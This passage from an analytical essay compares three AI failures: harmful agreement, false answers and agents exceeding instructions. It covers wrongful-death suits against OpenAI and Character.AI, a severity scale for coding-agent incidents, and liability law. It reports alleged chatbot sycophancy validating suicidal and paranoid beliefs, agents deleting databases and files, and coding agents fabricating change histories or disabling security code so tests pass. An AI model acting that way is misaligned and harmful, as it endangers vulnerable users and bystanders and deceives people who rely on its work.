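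Harmful agreement can continue even though it should be the easiest of the three failures to stop, since the user reads every message and can close the window. A user absorbed in the conversation usually wants to keep going, and other people may not know that they need to step in. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, is suing OpenAI over the suicide of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, he said that ChatGPT had made his son believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The family had not been worried about the chatbot, which Mathias first used for schoolwork, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

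The suit alleges that Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March 2026, weeks before his death in April, and that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The family's claims have not been established in court. If they are true, a warning could have reached his parents at any point during those weeks, whereas PocketOS's founder had nine seconds to intervene.

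Most false answers do little harm, but a few may have contributed to deaths. Wang and colleagues describe a chatbot persona that told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment that it was real and gave him an address where they could meet. He died while trying to get there. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's allegation that inaccurate advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Correcting such an answer is easy before the user acts on it, but may achieve nothing afterward. A false answer can also be sycophantic, for example if it tells a user that a medicine is unnecessary because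 the user hopes to hear that.

These failures often harm people who never used the tool. Wang and colleagues observe that the person who gives an agent a task, the person it harms and the person who has to repair the damage are often different people. After a volunteer maintainer of a software project rejected an agent's code, the agent published a post accusing him of discrimination. An AI system run by the news app NewsBreak published an invented account of a murder on Christmas Day, and the local police had to deny it publicly.

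The most serious such case involves support for a harmful belief. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams could not have protected herself by using ChatGPT more carefully, because her son was the one using it.

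### A five-point scale for coding agents

Al Hasan and Biswas graded the severity of all 547 incidents in their study. Their scale, modelled on one that engineers use for security flaws, reflects both the damage and the work of repairing it.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate and irreversible harm | Deleting 3,000 lines of working code |
| 4, high | Severe harm that someone can repair with a lot of manual work | Making up a history of changes to hide an error |
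| 3, medium | Silent degradation | Disabling security code so that failing tests pass |
| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | Restructuring a program for no good reason |
| 1, negligible | Trivial faults of style | No immediate effect on how the program runs |

The reviewers scored 150 incidents as critical and 176 as high, together almost 60% of the total. People are more likely to report serious failures, and the reviewers removed bugs with no operational impact before grading the rest, so most failures of coding agents may not be severe.

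Severity differs less between types of task than the paper suggests. It concludes that most severe incidents come from tasks in which an agent changes files or settings, and that read-only tasks are "comparatively safe". About 65% of bug-fixing incidents and 68% of set-up incidents scored four or five. For optimisation and documentation, the paper reports only that over half scored three or lower, so nearly half could have scored four or five.

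A bigger problem is that graders may not know whether the damage can be repaired, which is what separates a four from a five, the top score. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't restore his deleted database. The deletion would have scored five while he believed that, and at most four once the rollback worked. The $2,400 cloud bill scored five, although it built up over six months and the definition requires immediate harm. The score seems to reflect that the money was gone, but a cloud company could have refunded it.

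The scale doesn't work well for chatbots. Allan Brooks's delusion lasted about three weeks and left him in therapy, so it might score four. A suicide would score five, the same as the cloud bill. Al Hasan and Biswas never meant to compare the two, but using their scale for chatbots would require more levels at the top, or separate scores for the size of the harm and whether it can be reversed.

The severity of a false answer is hard to grade because the harm depends on what the user does next. In the hypothetical tenant's case, the ten-day rule might score one if she reads the housing act before acting, and five if she withholds her rent and loses her home. The search tool gives the same answer both times, so a grader would have to score what happened to her instead of the answer.

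### What users can know, see, stop and undo

Wang and colleagues compare failures by how much control the user has. They argue that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on the tool's set-up as well as its model. The important variable is how much the tool does between points of human involvement. If it buys or deletes something in that interval, the user finds out too late to prevent it. With a different set-up, the same model doing the same task might have asked first, or might have been unable to act.

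They also argue that users have too few options between letting an agent run freely and switching it off. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's Weather app, the company disabled the whole feature. When a German man's Alexa started playing music at full volume at 2 am while he was out, he couldn't stop it from his phone. Neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged the device.

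The study's counts fit part of this argument. People had no real chance to intervene before the failure took effect in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%), compared with 6 of the 453 low-autonomy incidents (1%). But the shares with no effective repair were much closer, at 8% of high-autonomy incidents and 5% of low-autonomy ones. The incidents aren't a representative sample, but the figures suggest that autonomy affects people's chance to stop a failure more than their chance to repair it.

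False statements can be hard to fix because a model may repeat them, as Copilot did with its false claims about a German journalist. ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, and OpenAI reportedly refused to correct or delete it.

Accounts of whether a failure was reversible are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues describe Summer Yue's emails as irreversibly deleted, but the emails may still have been in Gmail's trash.

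Their argument is weaker for sycophancy. A user in a delusional spiral can read the whole exchange and leave at any time, so he seems to have nearly complete control. The model can also matter more than the set-up. In April 2025, ChatGPT became much more flattering after OpenAI updated its model, even though the chat window stayed the same.

Changes to the system prompt greatly reduced sycophancy in tests. Companies can also limit how long a conversation lasts, as Microsoft did after its Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and urged him to leave his wife. A similar limit would have interrupted Brooks's 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT, although he could have started another.

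Users can see a false answer without knowing that it is false. The company behind the tenant's search tool could help her without improving its model, by showing the passage that is supposed to support each claim. She might then notice that the passage gives no deadline.

To compare failures, we need to know how much harm people suffered as well as how much control they had. Operator's user had no chance to stop the agent from buying eggs, but he lost only about $31.

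### When a rarer failure costs more

A simple formula combines the frequency of a failure with its severity and the chance of recovery:

expected loss = p × [r × C + (1 − r) × L]

Here p is the chance that a task leads to the failure, r is the chance of recovering from it, C is the cost of recovery, and L is the loss if there is no recovery. The following numbers are invented.

| Failure | p | r | C | L | Expected loss per task |
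|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | 1 in 50 | 98% | $5 | $500 | $0.30 |
| Deletion without a separate copy | 1 in 2,000 | 20% | $200 | $20,000 | $8.02 |
| Deletion with a separate copy | 1 in 2,000 | 98% | $200 | $20,000 | $0.30 |

Without a separate copy, the expected loss from deletion is 0.0005 × (0.2 × $200 + 0.8 × $20,000), or $8.02. Deletion is 40 times rarer than the false answer, but its expected loss is about 27 times as high. Almost all of that loss comes from irreversible deletions. Keeping a separate copy reduces the expected loss by 96%, even though it doesn't make the agent less likely to delete data.

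Harmful agreement is harder to include because L can be a death. Suppose we set L at $10 million, close to the values US regulators use to decide how much to spend on preventing a death. If agreement by a chatbot caused the death of one user in a million each year, the expected annual loss would be $10 per user, and there would be 800 deaths a year among 800 million users. At a rate of one in 100 million, the expected loss would fall to 10 cents per user and the deaths to eight a year. Nobody knows the true rate, so we can't use the formula to judge whether harmful agreement is worse overall than the other two failures.

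The chance of recovery also changes with time. Nick Davidov could restore his wife's photographs from iCloud within 30 days of the deletion, but the chance would have fallen sharply on the 31st day. A company that runs a million tasks can accept an occasional loss, but an average is a poor guide for someone like the translator in the invented example, who has only one set of her father's letters.

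### Compensation for false answers

Compensation is a form of recovery for the person who receives it, but it mostly moves the loss to somebody else. It also gives companies a reason to prevent future failures.

Recovery worked well in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal found it liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for the extra fare, plus interest and fees, about 15 months after he had booked.

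Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation and could calculate his loss to the cent. The false statement also came from the website of the company selling him the ticket. The tenant would have a harder case, because her landlord has no connection with the search tool and never promised to return the deposit within ten days.

People can also sue for defamation if an AI tool makes false claims about them, but two early US cases went badly for the plaintiffs. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with him. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and Walters couldn't show any loss.

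*Battle v. Microsoft* concerned an AI search result in which Bing confused Jeffery Battle, who ran an aerospace business, with a convicted terrorist who had almost the same name. In October 2024, a federal court sent the dispute to private arbitration without ruling on whether the result was defamatory.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have a stronger case against Google. It alleges that customers cancelled contracts because AI Overviews showed a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company. If it can prove this, it will have the evidence of loss that Walters lacked. The case was unresolved at the end of 2025.

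### Lawsuits over deaths

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. He had formed an intense attachment to one of its companion chatbots over ten months and died by suicide in February 2024. Her lawsuit alleged that the chatbot was "fueling his obsessive attachment", as quoted by Wang and colleagues. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle.

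The settlement means no court will decide whether the chatbot caused his death. Companies can settle without admitting liability, as Apple did when it paid $95 million over claims that Siri had recorded people who hadn't activated it.

The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, filed *Raine v. OpenAI* on 26 August 2025, and the case is ongoing. They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The day the suit was filed, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services.

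In early 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the Raine case with others against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) also lists Brooks's suit. According to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represent some of the families, the court found that the cases raise common questions of law and fact. That finding concerns how to organise the cases, not whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. Focal News reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026.

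A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which strict liability would not cover. The families argue that ChatGPT is defective because OpenAI designed it to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, so it is unclear whether strict liability will apply.

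If OpenAI wins that argument, the families can still try to prove negligence. They would have to show that the company's carelessness contributed to a death, which may be difficult while the clinical evidence is so uncertain. A full transcript would help, especially if it showed the chatbot introducing a dangerous idea or encouraging a plan.

Cases brought by bystanders also raise the question of what a company owes people who never used its product. Adams's estate is suing OpenAI in the coordinated proceeding, and OpenAI has tried and failed to end a separate suit by Soelberg's estate. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss that suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had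 no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include encouragement of delusions, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and agents that act against the user's intention, so the suits cover false answers, harmful agreement and agents that exceed their instructions. These claims may be easier to prove than a family's claim because they concern what OpenAI told the public and don't depend on the cause of one person's death. They are still allegations, and a state that wins may obtain a penalty or a change to the product without restoring anything to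 a particular user.

### Refunds, liability limits and losses that money cannot repair

Most failures never reach a court, so users depend on what the company offers them. This is often a refund, based on the price of the service rather than the size of the loss. Replit promised Lemkin his money back, and Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee for the Australian report that contained invented references. A refund is reasonable when the customer has mainly lost money on bad work, but it would mean little to Tassos M, who lost photographs and other media from a whole drive.

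Companies also limit what users can claim. In its US terms of use of December 2024, OpenAI capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A user who had paid $20 a month for a year could claim at most $240, about half of Moffatt's loss in US dollars. Courts don't always enforce such limits. In Britain, a business can't use its terms to exclude liability for a death caused by its negligence. A limit in a user's contract also doesn't normally bind people whom the user harms.

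Arbitration clauses, like the one that took Battle's case out of court, can make it harder for the public to learn from a failure. A private hearing may compensate one person fairly without other users finding out what went wrong.

Neither money nor a correction can fully repair some of these losses. Money can pay for rebuilding a database, re-editing a television season, or therapy after a delusion, but it can't restore a marriage that ended during the delusion or bring back a child. When an AI tool falsely calls someone a criminal, damages may cover lost work without removing the suspicion. A published correction helps only if it reaches the people who read the accusation, and the accused person usually can't find out who they are.
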